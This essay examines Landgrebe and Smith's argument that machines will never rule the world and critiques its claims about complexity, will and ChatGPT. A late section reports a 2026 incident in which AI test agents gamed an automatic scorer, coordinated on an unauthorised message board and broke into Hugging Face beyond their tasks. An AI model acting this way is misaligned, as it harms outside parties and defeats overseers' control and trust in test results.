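# Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe's talks on "Why Machines Will Never Rule the World"

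## The authors, their argument and where they presented it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that would match human beings across everything they do with their minds. Narrow AI does only the kind of task it was built or trained for, such as playing Go or filtering spam. Jobst Landgrebe, a German AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo in New York State, do not object to narrow AI, which Landgrebe's company sells. But in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that nobody will ever build an AGI, for mathematical reasons that have nothing to do with the speed or memory of computers. Routledge released the book on 12 August 2022. Over the following year, the two men presented its argument to philosophers, engineers, podcasters, a clergyman and a Berlin television station.

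### The authors and their earlier papers

Landgrebe trained as a physician and biochemist. He took up mathematics to interpret the large amount of data from his experiments, but found that the mathematics never quite fitted the biology. In *Why AI will never rule the world*, Luke Dormehl's (2022) interview with him for the technology site *Digital Trends*, he said that he left academia for the AI business in his mid-thirties and found the same mismatch there. When customers asked for chatbots, he told them that chatbots wouldn't work because nobody could model that kind of system properly. His firm, Cognotekt of Cologne, has supplied software for insurance claims, real estate management and medical billing since 2013. He is the grandson of Ludwig Landgrebe, a well-known phenomenologist, and the book draws a good deal on phenomenology, which studies experience from the inside.

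Smith works on ontology, which in philosophy is the study of what kinds of things there are. In data science, an ontology is a controlled catalogue of those kinds, which lets two hospitals' databases use the same term for the same thing. Smith leads the development of Basic Formal Ontology, a general framework on which more than 450 groups build their catalogues, according to the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*. The framework is also an international standard, and his publisher describes it as the first piece of philosophy to become one.

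Landgrebe and Smith's first joint paper on the subject, *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019), had the fairly modest aim of improving AI. They listed what a neural network needs before it can learn a task: a great many digital examples that pair an input with the right output, and a repeating process that produces them. Spam filtering meets these conditions because people keep sorting the same junk in the same way. Predicting the oil price doesn't, because political events bear no steady relation to it. They argued that language doesn't meet them either. In January 2019 they gave Google Translate a German sentence about ordering a man named Mehl to run, and got back an English one about ordering flour to run (*Mehl* is German for flour). They proposed using formal ontologies, of the sort Smith builds, to supply some of the missing meaning.

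By December of that year they had moved on to arguing that AGI is impossible. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that general intelligence requires dialogue, and that no program can conduct human dialogue because no mathematical model can capture it. They gave several reasons why no model can. What comes next in a conversation depends on more than its present state, which rules out a large family of standard models. Human dialogue also varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect a representative sample of it. And speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid, so recordings can't capture it.

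In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) then moved from conversation to a less demanding standard, the intelligence of insects. They used the roboticist Rodney Brooks's definition, under which an intelligent artefact must move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. They concluded that engineers can't build a machine that reaches even the level of a bee.

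Smith and Landgrebe stated their claim more strongly over time. In 2019 they said the obstacle was "our current mathematics". In 2021 they allowed that suitable methods might still arrive if mathematics and physics changed at their foundations. In the book their answer is "not ever", and they apply it even to a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

### The argument in steps

By AGI the authors mean an AI at least as intelligent as human beings, or one that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as they do. The argument then goes like this:

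1. To build an AGI, engineers would need technology with an intelligence at least comparable to ours. (This follows from the definition.)
2. The only way to get such technology is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system.
3. Computers run only mathematical models, so the software would need a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves.
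4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

The argument depends on step 2 more than it seems to. The definition requires only a machine that copes as well as people do, and it might do so without working anything like a brain. The authors consider other routes to AGI elsewhere in the book and reject them all. Several critics later attacked step 2.

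Smith and Landgrebe also conclude that there will be no Singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass us and go on improving without us. To reach it, a machine would have to engineer another machine cleverer than itself. In the early stages it would need human help, so it would have to persuade people to take on a series of very complicated projects. Only an AGI could do that, and they argue that there will never be one.

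In step 4, the authors deny that anyone can have a model of a complex system that is, in the book's key phrase, "synoptic and adequate". Such a model would cover the whole system and predict its behavior well enough for engineers to build on. Weather forecasts are not a counterexample, because they hold in detail for a few days and only in general terms after that. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge bodies of text to produce likely continuations, are not counterexamples either. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, class them as partial models that get syntax mostly right.

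Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and their argument doesn't depend on a soul. They hold that we can't know a brain's workings, not that those workings would be uncomputable if we knew them. Simulating one brain from physics would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe conceded to Dormehl that with a perfect understanding of every molecule we could probably write it all down in equations and replicate it on a computer. But in his and Smith's view we can't write those equations, because the structure of our brains allows only limited models of nature. They therefore see the limit as one of human mathematics, and they extend it to the models that people obtain with the help of optimisation algorithms.

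The book distinguishes three kinds of impossibility. Some things are impossible with today's technology but can become possible later. Others would break the laws of physics, and the authors' example is swimming in a very viscous fluid. This example is slightly wrong, because the theorem they cite rules out only strokes that look the same when played backwards, and bacteria do swim in such conditions. The third kind is mathematical, as with the halting problem, where no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. The authors' claim of impossibility is mainly of this third kind.

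Their favourite comparison is between an AGI and a perpetual motion machine. To the objection that the laws of physics could turn out differently or that someone could discover new mathematics, they reply that the new mathematics would have to go further than the invention of the calculus, that Feynman and Heisenberg concluded no such advance would come, and that nobody has even proposed one. "We are not holding our breath," Smith remarked in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). The comparison makes their argument look a little stronger than it is. A perpetual motion machine would violate thermodynamics, and Turing proved that the halting problem has no solution. The claim about complex systems rests on evidence rather than a proof, namely a survey of existing modelling methods and the failure of very good physicists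 to find better ones.

### Logic systems and complex systems

The argument depends on which systems count as complex. The authors contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour we can predict with known mathematics to within the error of measurement. The example in Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 paper is a steam engine. Its pistons keep passing through the same positions, the list of quantities that describe it stays fixed, and the driver can set the train's speed through the boiler pressure. Everything that people engineer is a logic system in this sense, including neural networks such as GPT-3, which is complicated, with 175 billion parameters, but not complex.

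The same paper's example of a complex system is a group of children in a school playground. Patterns emerge, but any of them can dissolve at any moment for an open-ended number of reasons, so no amount of watching yields a law. The National Association of Scholars, an American body that hosted Smith and Landgrebe in October 2022, summarized the contrast by calling AI a logic system and human intelligence a complex one. It also called the step from one to the other "logically" impossible, which is a stronger claim than the authors' "mathematically" impossible.

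Chapter 7 of the book gives complex systems seven properties:

1. Evolutionary character. New elements and new kinds of element appear, old ones go, and the boundary of the system shifts. A child who learns to swim can now behave in ways that an earlier description of the child had no variable for.
2. Element-dependent interactions. What the parts do to one another depends on what sort of parts they are. Mass and motion are all that matters about a planet in Newton's solar system, whereas the molecules in a cell have different jobs, and can change them.
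3. Force overlay. Several of the basic physical forces act together, where in the solar system gravity does nearly all the work.
4. Non-ergodicity. Averages over time, or over many cases, misdescribe what any single case will do.
5. Drivenness. Energy keeps flowing in, so the system doesn't settle into equilibrium. Anything that eats is driven.
6. Context-dependence. The parts and their interactions change with the surroundings, as when an animal behaves one way in the forest and another way in town.
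7. Chaos. Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later.

The authors say that human intelligence has all seven properties, but that any one of them would make a system complex. This is partly a matter of definition, since a logic system is one with none of them. The more substantial reason is that each property removes something a predictive model needs. A model has a fixed phase space, with one dimension for every quantity that can vary, so it no longer describes a system that develops a new kind of element. If the system is chaotic, a measurement error too small to notice eventually grows large enough to ruin the forecast.

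One out of seven is a low threshold, and ordinary machines seem to cross it. A laptop, for example, is driven because it draws power. Landgrebe and Smith answer by considering a machine only in its main function. A steam engine is a logic system when considered as something that pulls a train, but a complex system when considered as a boiler that sheds heat. A nuclear reactor stays a logic system until it gets out of control. But then the label depends partly on what one wants to know about the system, and one could ask whether thinking is a brain function that is easier to model than the brain itself. Landgrebe and Smith say no, because they infer from the effects of drugs and neurological disease that thinking takes the whole system. Those effects show that the parts matter, but hardly that a model would need every one of them.

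Non-ergodicity does the most work in the argument, and the 2026 paper has the authors' plainest account of it. Take some quantity that changes over time and write down its value at each step as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The process is ergodic if the average over one very long run settles at the average over many parallel runs, which is the expected value μ:

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n} \longrightarrow \mu \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

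This holds in an idealised bottle of water at rest, since over time each molecule is as likely to be in one part of the bottle as in another. It fails if the bottle is shaken or heated. The paper also borrows a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a single player who wins as often as she loses has her money multiplied by an average of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with a dollar and plays 100 rounds, the expected holding is about $131, while the typical player has about half a cent.

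Training adjusts a neural network until its average error on the examples is small. Theory guarantees a small error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. The authors argue that they never do, because human life is non-ergodic. Smith made this point without the mathematics at a seminar in Lugano, which the local university, USI, reported in *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). He explained that the training data must vary as much as the material the system will later encounter, and that nobody can assemble such data for language or the mind.

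The gamble also reveals a weakness in the argument, because it is non-ergodic and yet we have just modelled it completely in a few lines of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the toy case doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. That may be true, but then something besides non-ergodicity prevents us from modelling those systems, when any one of the seven properties was supposed to be enough to do so.

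### The talks of 2022 and 2023

Smith directs the National Center for Ontological Research (NCOR), whose wiki has two lists of appearances, *Interviews and podcasts on Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and *Why Machines*. The lists sometimes differ. For example, one dates the *Digital Trends* interview 8 August and the other 25 September, which is the date on the transcript. Both lists omit the Lugano seminar.

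| Date | Host | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2022 | Blog of the APA, Charlie Taben | Video interview, on the blog from 23 September |
| 2 September 2022 | Cornell University, Oliver Gao | Conversation on systems |
| 25 September 2022 | *Digital Trends*, Dormehl | Written interview |
| 27 September 2022 | Wirkman Comments, with David Ramsay Steele | Podcast |
| 4 October 2022 | National Association of Scholars, J. Scott Turner | Webinar |
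| 15 October 2022 | University of Zurich, Philosophy and AI Research Group | Lecture |
| 30 November 2022 | Irreverend, Rev. Jamie Franklin | Podcast on AI and faith |
| 13 January 2023 | Kontrafunk, Matthias Matussek | Radio interview in German, Landgrebe only |
| 30 January 2023 | Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, Richard Hanania | Podcast |
| February 2023 | TV Berlin, *Politicum* | Two television programmes in German |
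| 16 February 2023 | Robert Cibis | Interview |
| March 2023 | USI, Lugano | Seminar |
| March or April 2023 | UKCommons, Alex Thomson | Interview |
| 5 May 2023 | The Pangburn Hangout | Conversation |
| 19 May 2023 | National Association of Scholars, with Steven Peterson | Discussion of ChatGPT |
| 23 May 2023 | Reality Check Radio | Interview, Landgrebe only |
| 29 May 2023 | Data Skeptic, Kyle Polich | Podcast |
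| 21 July 2023 | Fidias Podcast | Podcast |

Only four of these eighteen entries are from universities or philosophical bodies. Taben, who interviewed Smith and Landgrebe for the APA's blog, is an investment banker with a philosophy degree. Gao directs systems engineering at Cornell. An institute in the theology faculty organised the Lugano seminar, which also included Emma Tieffenbach, Stefan Wolf and the philosopher Tim Crane.

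Many of the other hosts work in politics or religion. Turner moderated the first webinar for the National Association of Scholars, part of a series called Restoring the Sciences, and ran the association's project on the "Intrusion of Diversity in the Sciences". Steele is a libertarian writer who wrote a book on why socialist planners can't calculate, a subject with its own theory of complexity and prediction. Hanania's centre studies partisanship, and Franklin is a clergyman. These hosts had reasons to be interested in a limit on what machines and models can do, but their work didn't involve testing claims about phase spaces.

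Hardly anyone in the lists both builds AI and disagrees with the authors. Among the hosts, Polich, whose podcast covers data science, comes closest. *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a podcast on AI research, discussed the book on 15 December 2022, but its guest was Walid Saba of Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI. In his endorsement at the front of the book, Saba had already called Landgrebe and Smith's case perhaps the strongest anyone had made against strong AI. The two entries in NCOR Wiki that sound like arguments between opponents are later. In a *Doom Debates* episode of October 2024, the host, Liron Shapira, reacted to Landgrebe, and in November 2025 the Aporia podcast held a debate on whether anyone can engineer intelligence.

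## The claim that a machine without a will is no danger: the Digital Trends interview and the Soho Forum debate

The impossibility argument alone doesn't justify the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, because a machine could fall well short of human intelligence and still do a lot of damage. Smith and Landgrebe therefore add a second claim, that computers can't have a will. They explained it to Dormehl in the *Digital Trends* interview of September 2022. A year later, Landgrebe argued in a public debate in New York that AI doesn't threaten our survival.

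### What they told Digital Trends

Dormehl asked whether we could copy the brain artificially if we understood it in enough detail, and whether intelligence or sentience would follow. Landgrebe replied that the name "neural network" is a complete misnomer, since the software has nothing to do with how brains work. He said we understand some aspects of the most primitive bacterial cell but have no model of how it works. A neuron is much more complicated, he added, and the brain connects billions of them.

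The claim that there is "no model" is too strong. In 2012 Markus Covert's group at Stanford published a computer simulation of a whole bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, that included every gene whose function biologists knew. But it left out the effects of the remaining genes, even though this bacterium has one of the smallest genomes of any free-growing organism. So Landgrebe could fairly call it another partial model.

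Smith also said that much of what goes on in the brain happens at a scale that our imaging equipment can't capture and probably never will, so we don't know what is responsible for consciousness. He counted this question, and the question of whether the will is free, among the philosophical problems that will "always be unsolvable" and that we should therefore ignore. He is sure that people have a will, free or not, by which he means that they can have intentions and goals. He said that, as far as the available evidence goes, computers can't have one.

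It is odd to be so confident about computers after saying that nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness. If we don't know what gives people a will either, we don't know what a machine would need to have one. Landgrebe also concedes in the same interview that a perfect understanding of every molecule would probably let us replicate the brain on a computer, which makes this confidence even harder to justify. If such a replica had a will, then being a computer wouldn't rule one out, and the obstacle would be our ignorance. The claim would then be that we'll never know how to give a computer a will. That is weaker than saying that no computer could ever come to have one, since evolution produced creatures with wills without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith reject the comparison with evolution because engineers build a machine from a model with a fixed list of variables, so they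 think a will couldn't arise in it.

Dormehl also asked why the idea of superintelligence attracts people. Landgrebe gave an answer that he said isn't in the book: the elites are no longer Christians and needed a replacement for God. He quoted the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner as saying "I am my own god", and reasoned that anyone who wants to be God also wants to create something. He put the attraction down to "hyper-narcissistic tendencies in our culture". This may be partly true of Silicon Valley. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who knows those circles well, has also described a new religion there. But people can be right about something even if they believe it for bad reasons. The explanation also fits people who want to build a superintelligence better than people who fear one, and the book's subtitle is aimed at people who are afraid.

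Landgrebe predicted that people would accept his and Smith's argument in the medium term and do better applied mathematics as a result, because they would choose problems that mathematics can solve, as Einstein did with Brownian motion. Smith thought people were already learning the lesson from failed projects. He said the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had given a famous contractor about $10 billion and got nothing for it. He was probably thinking of JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion that the Pentagon awarded to Microsoft and cancelled in 2021. But JEDI was for cloud computing and ended after a long legal fight with Amazon, so it is poor evidence that AI doesn't work.

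### The argument about the will

According to Smith, the fear that the book answers came from writing about the Singularity, and he named Elon Musk and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers. His "core argument" against Bostrom takes up two sentences of the interview. With its assumptions written out, and with the support that Smith gave later in the conversation, it looks like this:

1. Every AI system is mathematical.
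2. Nobody can model a will mathematically.
3. So no machine can have a will.
4. A machine that has no will can't have an evil will.
5. We have reason to fear a machine itself only if it has an evil will.
6. So we have no reason to fear machines themselves.

Smith did allow that we can still fear machines the way we fear guns, because people with evil ends may be managing them. In that case, he said, the evil is in the people who build and program the AI.

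The fifth step is the weak one, because the danger Bostrom describes does not depend on malice. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because nothing in its goal protects them. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that no machine will ever be clever enough to do this, but that answer repeats the impossibility argument, and the point about the will adds nothing to it.

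The comparison with guns is incomplete too. Guns also kill people when nobody has evil ends, as when somebody drops one or cleans one that he thinks is empty. And a gun does one thing when someone pulls the trigger, whereas an AI agent takes many steps between the instruction and the result, some of which its user won't foresee. Few such agents existed in September 2022, so the comparison came more naturally then. Smith may well be right that only people can be evil, and this matters for deciding whom to blame, but we can't judge from it how much danger we are in.

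### The Soho Forum debate

Landgrebe argued against fear of AI before a live audience at the Sheen Center in New York on 14 November 2023. The Soho Forum (2023), a debating series, set the resolution that AI poses "a threat to the survival of humanity" and that government must actively address it. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future Mind at Florida Atlantic University and works with Congress on AI policy, spoke for the resolution, and Landgrebe opposed it. Gene Epstein, the forum's director, moderated, according to Reason Foundation's *SOHO Forum Debate* (2023). The recording lasts an hour and three quarters and came out three days later as a podcast episode, The Soho Forum Debates' *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2023).

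There is no published transcript. The programme note, also on Reason magazine's page *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, gives the speakers' careers and the side each took, but none of their arguments.

Under the wording of the resolution, Schneider had to establish both that the threat exists and that government must act on it, while Landgrebe could win by refuting either claim. The argument about the will would have helped him against the idea of a machine that turns on us of its own accord, but less against the resolution as a whole, which also covers people who use AI as a weapon. Smith had granted that danger when he brought up guns, which governments regulate.

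There is also no published vote. The Soho Forum normally polls its audience before and after a debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. Epstein counts any margin below five points as a tie, according to *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. The forum's *Past Events* page links to a video and a podcast of this debate but gives no result. A result would have been hard to interpret anyway. Five of the forum's other debates in 2023 were about libertarianism or anarcho-capitalism, and an audience member who distrusts government could have voted against the resolution while believing that AI might kill everyone.

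### Power without a will

Two contributors to a 2024 symposium on the book, in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, disputed the conclusion that we have nothing to fear. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) grants for the sake of argument that computers can't model every complex system well, but replies that people can't either and still manage. Even if there is a limit to how well any computer can cope with the world, he argues, some computers might still cope better than we do, including at "power-seeking tasks". He gives the example of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends largely on humans, a cleverer species that never mastered complex systems either.

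Landgrebe and Smith replied that Simon doesn't understand that power-seeking presupposes a will. Chimpanzees and computers can both beat us at many tasks, they wrote, but chimpanzees have a will and computers can never have one. The reply misquotes Simon's aside "just ask the chimpanzees" as "just as the chimpanzees". This turns the chimpanzees into an example of creatures that outdo us, when Simon meant them as an example of creatures that lost to us.

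Their reply to Simon concedes a good deal, because he was writing about tasks, and many of these bring power to whoever does them well, such as making money, persuading voters or getting into other people's computers. If a computer can outdo us at tasks without having a will, it can presumably outdo us at some of these, if somebody sets it the task. Even without a will to choose power as its goal, a machine may acquire money and access while doing something else that a person asked for, because they are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom made this point long ago, and the reply to Simon doesn't address it.

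The other objection comes from a reader who accepts the impossibility argument. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) begins with Karel Čapek's 1920 play about a robot revolt, *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". Fjelland, an emeritus professor at the University of Bergen, agrees that nothing like this will happen. But he doubts that ruling the world takes general intelligence, and cites the politicians of the past decade as evidence. He also says that he doesn't mean "rule" literally. He worries about what technology does to us through propaganda, surveillance and, above all, the "degeneration effect", by which we lose skills we stop practising.

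Fjelland takes two transport cases from the writer Nicholas Carr. In the first, an airliner approaching Buffalo on autopilot began to lose lift. The autopilot disengaged, and the captain pulled the controls back when he should have pushed them forward. All forty-nine people on board died. (Fjelland dates the crash to 1989, but it happened in 2009.) In the second, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston in 1995, and about an hour into the voyage its GPS antenna came out of position. The crew trusted the display while the ship drifted off course for some thirty hours and ended up on a sandbar.

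Neither case involves an evil will, in the machine or in anyone who managed it, so both count against Smith's fifth step. Both were also accidents, and far from machines ruling anything, even loosely. Surveillance and propaganda come closer, but people give the orders, and Smith's allowance about guns already covers them. The objection does succeed against the book's subtitle. Fjelland points out that the book devotes little more than half a page, at the very end, to AI's effects on the world, and that Landgrebe and Smith treat lost jobs there as the main challenge and expect new ones to appear. He suggests removing that page, dropping the subtitle and changing the title.

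Landgrebe and Smith answered that their book is about whether we can create intelligence, and that judging the value of technology is a job for sociologists. They agreed that drivers are forgetting how to read maps, but thought most people have only moved their repetitive habits from the rosary to the iPhone and are no more stupid for it. Leaving such judgements to sociologists doesn't fit well with the message on the book's cover not to be afraid, which is itself a judgement about technology.

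### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tests of how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

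Many of these agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They began looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

OpenAI had asked the agents to hack only practice targets, but a real company was broken into. So far as anyone has found, none of the people running the tests had evil ends. Smith's comparison with guns leaves out this kind of harm. The break-in also differs from a gun going off by accident, because the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their tasks and joined in anyway.

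It is harder to say whether they had a will. On Smith's definition they would need intentions and goals. OpenAI had supplied the goal of passing the test, but not the plan to study the scorer or the division of labour. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, adds that the agent which started the message board passed its work on to another with a larger budget. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

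If people had behaved like this, nobody would hesitate to call it intentional. But the evidence about motives comes from text that the models produced as they worked, and models learn to write from people, who constantly explain what they intend. There was also so much text that Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Landgrebe and Smith hold that only a conscious being can have intentions, and no transcript could settle whether these agents were conscious. As for an evil will, Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

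The argument about the will fails whether or not the agents had one. If they did, machines can have a will, and if they didn't, machines without a will can break into a company when nobody has told them to. Landgrebe and Smith could make the more modest claim that such machines do only limited harm because they have no ambitions beyond the task. The break-in was nothing like a threat to humanity's survival, but the agents kept going for days, with one continuing work that another had started, all for a test score.

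## The claim that ChatGPT changed nothing: the podcasts and lectures of 2023

Landgrebe told Dormehl that chatbots "won't work" about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He was probably right to turn his customers down, since the company chatbots of that period mostly followed scripts and annoyed people. But his reason, that nobody can model such a system, ought to have applied to ChatGPT too. He and Smith spent much of 2023 explaining why ChatGPT made no difference to their argument.

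### The appearances of 2023

Landgrebe gave the first interview, on radio, on 13 January, and NCOR Wiki lists it under the title "ChatGPT". On 30 January both men talked to Hanania for seventy minutes in the CSPI Podcast episode *Why the Singularity Might Never Come* (2023). The programme note lists their topics but doesn't give their arguments. One topic was why they didn't take ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E or DeepMind's work as a sign that general intelligence was imminent. The note calls a superintelligence that dominates humanity impossible "for all practical purposes", which is a weaker claim than the book's.

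At the Lugano seminar in March, Smith made his point about the variety of training data, and USI added in its report that the theory also explains ChatGPT's trouble with "extreme" contexts, such as scientific or philosophical language. On 29 March Smith was due to summarise Landgrebe and Smith's book in a public lecture at the University of Zurich and, according to the advance notice, finish with the reasons why ChatGPT is not intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith then appeared on Data Skeptic on 29 May. The programme note mentions their reasons why AI will "struggle" to reach human intelligence, but doesn't give them.

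### How a language model works, in their account

Smith put the case in writing the same year, in an essay for a volume from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. Smith (2023), in *ChatGPT*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Given a prompt, ChatGPT predicts which sequence of tokens (roughly, syllables) is most likely to come next, judging by its training data.
2. So it doesn't know anything. It never gives an answer because it knows the answer to be true.
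3. It draws only on its training data, which is more or less the internet on some day in the past. This data fixes the world it deals with, much as the software of a video game fixes the world of the game.
4. The real world consists of many overlapping complex systems that keep changing, and general intelligence has to cope with those.
5. So ChatGPT is narrow AI, like Google Translate, however many subjects it covers.

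Smith's example is a question about the philosopher J. K. Nyíri. ChatGPT came up with three: a dead father, his living son and an emeritus professor in Paris who was an expert on "heritagization". The real Kristóf Nyíri is Hungarian and co-edited the volume in which the essay appeared. Smith points out that ChatGPT does very well on J. K. Rowling, because the internet contains so much about Harry Potter. He adds that eliminating such fabrications would bring AGI no closer, since each new release would still base its answers on an unchanging world.

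Smith gets two details wrong, though neither error undermines his argument. He gives the program about 1.5 billion parameters, which was the size of GPT-2 in 2019 and less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-3. He also describes it as a very long polynomial equation, which it isn't. The difference matters because such networks can approximate any continuous function only if their building blocks are not polynomials, a theorem Landgrebe and Smith now cite.

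But predicting tokens doesn't rule out knowing things. The word "predict" describes a program's task, not what the program must do to perform it well. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. To predict the next word well, a program needs some grasp of the plot. Anyone who denies that this grasp is knowledge needs a reason other than the fact that the program is predicting.

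Training now also involves more than Smith describes. OpenAI had already tuned ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers. Developers have since trained models on mathematics and programming problems by letting them make many attempts and reinforcing the ones that a checker accepts. A model trained this way learns partly from text that no person wrote, so what it can learn is no longer limited by a snapshot of the internet.

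Smith grants that ChatGPT could respond "in its way" to prompts on every subject. He can still call it narrow only if the word covers any system whose abilities come from a fixed body of data. In the ordinary sense, ChatGPT was already much less narrow than a spam filter.

### The number of possible conversations

Three years before ChatGPT arrived, Landgrebe and Smith had already given another reason for thinking that no chatbot could hold a real conversation. In their 2019 paper on dialogue, they considered where the training data might come from and rejected the obvious sources. Interviews on YouTube are too stylised, they wrote, and recordings of people talking to Siri or Alexa only capture how people talk to machines. They wrote twice in the same passage that "nothing has changed", once about advances in machine learning and once about the growing supply of data.

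In their 2024 reply to the *Cosmos + Taxis* symposium, they added an argument about the number of possible conversations. They described a conversation as a chain of utterances and replies in which each depends on the others. They argued that after very few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in our galaxy, and that a few exchanges later the number exceeds that of stars in the universe. They concluded that nobody can obtain the material needed to train a model for conversation.

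They gave no figures, but suppose that at every turn a speaker has 1,000 sensible things to say. The number of possible conversations after *n* turns is then

$$1000^n = 10^{3n}$$

Four turns give 10¹² (a trillion) possible conversations, more than the few hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. Eight turns give 10²⁴, around the top of the usual estimates for the number of stars in the observable universe. A collection of a trillion different eight-turn conversations would contain one in every trillion of the possible ones.

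The arithmetic is fine, but it's a problem only if a model must have seen a conversation in order to continue it. If that were so, ChatGPT would break down with nearly everybody after a handful of turns, because by then nearly every conversation is new. If you tell a chatbot that your aunt keeps a tortoise called Vermicelli in her filing cabinet and ask where to look for Vermicelli, it will send you to the filing cabinet, although it's very unlikely that anyone ever wrote that conversation down. Smith's own example also supports this. It's hard to believe that the internet contained those three Nyíris, yet ChatGPT carried on fluently. It did get the facts wrong, which is a serious fault but a different one.

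If the number of possible conversations ruled out machine conversation, it would rule out human conversation too. Children hear only a tiny sample, some tens of millions of words, while they learn to talk, yet they go on to hold conversations that nobody has held before. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that children learn differently, by living among people and having intentions of their own. That may be true, but then the argument depends on this difference, and the number of conversations adds nothing to it.

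A better version of the argument would require a representative sample instead of a complete one. Size would then hardly matter, since pollsters interview two thousand people to find out about a hundred million. The objection would have to be that conversation keeps changing, so past samples don't represent future conversation, which is the argument from non-ergodicity again. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith conflate the two versions. Their argument requires new cases to come from a different distribution, but they state the condition for failure as if it were enough for some new cases to be missing from the training set, and they explain high benchmark scores by the overlap between the benchmark and the training set. On that reading, no model could be relied on with any new case, including spam filters, which they have always agreed can work.

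### "Certainly not": 2024 and 2025

In the same reply to the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith asked whether anything had changed since their book came out, perhaps because of what people had learned from ChatGPT. They answered "Certainly not", and didn't think anything ever would. They argued that general AI must be able to respond to novel situations, whereas ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about its training material.

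Landgrebe made the same argument in August 2024, when he and Smith appeared on The Bankers' Bookshelf, a podcast hosted by Paolo Sironi of IBM. According to the programme note's paraphrase, he said that AI, including ChatGPT, can't solve novel problems independently because it relies on patterns in existing data. He had given the mathematical reason that spring in an interview that Doom Debates later replayed. He said that mathematical models always need repetitive patterns, so AI is good for finding patterns and automating repetitive processes.

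This was already doubtful in August 2024. Less than three weeks before the podcast appeared, Google DeepMind announced that its programs had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. The problems were new, but people had first translated them into a formal language for the programs, so Landgrebe could have argued that the programs had not solved them "independently".

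The second edition of the book came out in 2025, and its publisher describes Landgrebe and Smith's core argument as unchanged. That November, they discussed it with Adam Haman, a libertarian and professional poker player who hosts Haman Nature, in *Why A.I. Will Never Rule The World* (2025). *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* (Kinsella, 2025) transcribes a part of the conversation that Kinsella enjoyed, in which Haman asked whether both men were 100% certain of their claims about the limits of AI and ruled out 99% as an answer.

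Smith replied that he had a new slogan for questions like this. He said it doesn't matter whether he and Landgrebe believe it 100%, because "you only ever achieve greatness through bravery". Saying that they might be wrong would be rather boring, he added, so they say that it's impossible. Haman laughed, and Smith was presumably half joking. A bold claim also has some value because other people can try to refute it. But stating a theorem doesn't take bravery, so the slogan is hard to reconcile with the words "mathematically impossible".

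### The poker prediction

Smith said that machines beat people at chess, Go and many video games because those are closed systems, in which mathematics can find winning strategies. As he understood it, machines had beaten people at poker only when the players couldn't see one another. He predicted that nobody will ever create a machine that can beat people at face-to-face poker.

The well-known poker programs don't settle this. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tuomas Sandholm* is an interview with a co-creator of Libratus, which in 2017 became the first program to beat top players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The match lasted 120,000 hands, but the opponents played through screens, so Libratus never saw their faces. Haman told Smith that, as far as he knew, nobody had bothered trying to get a computer to read its opponents.

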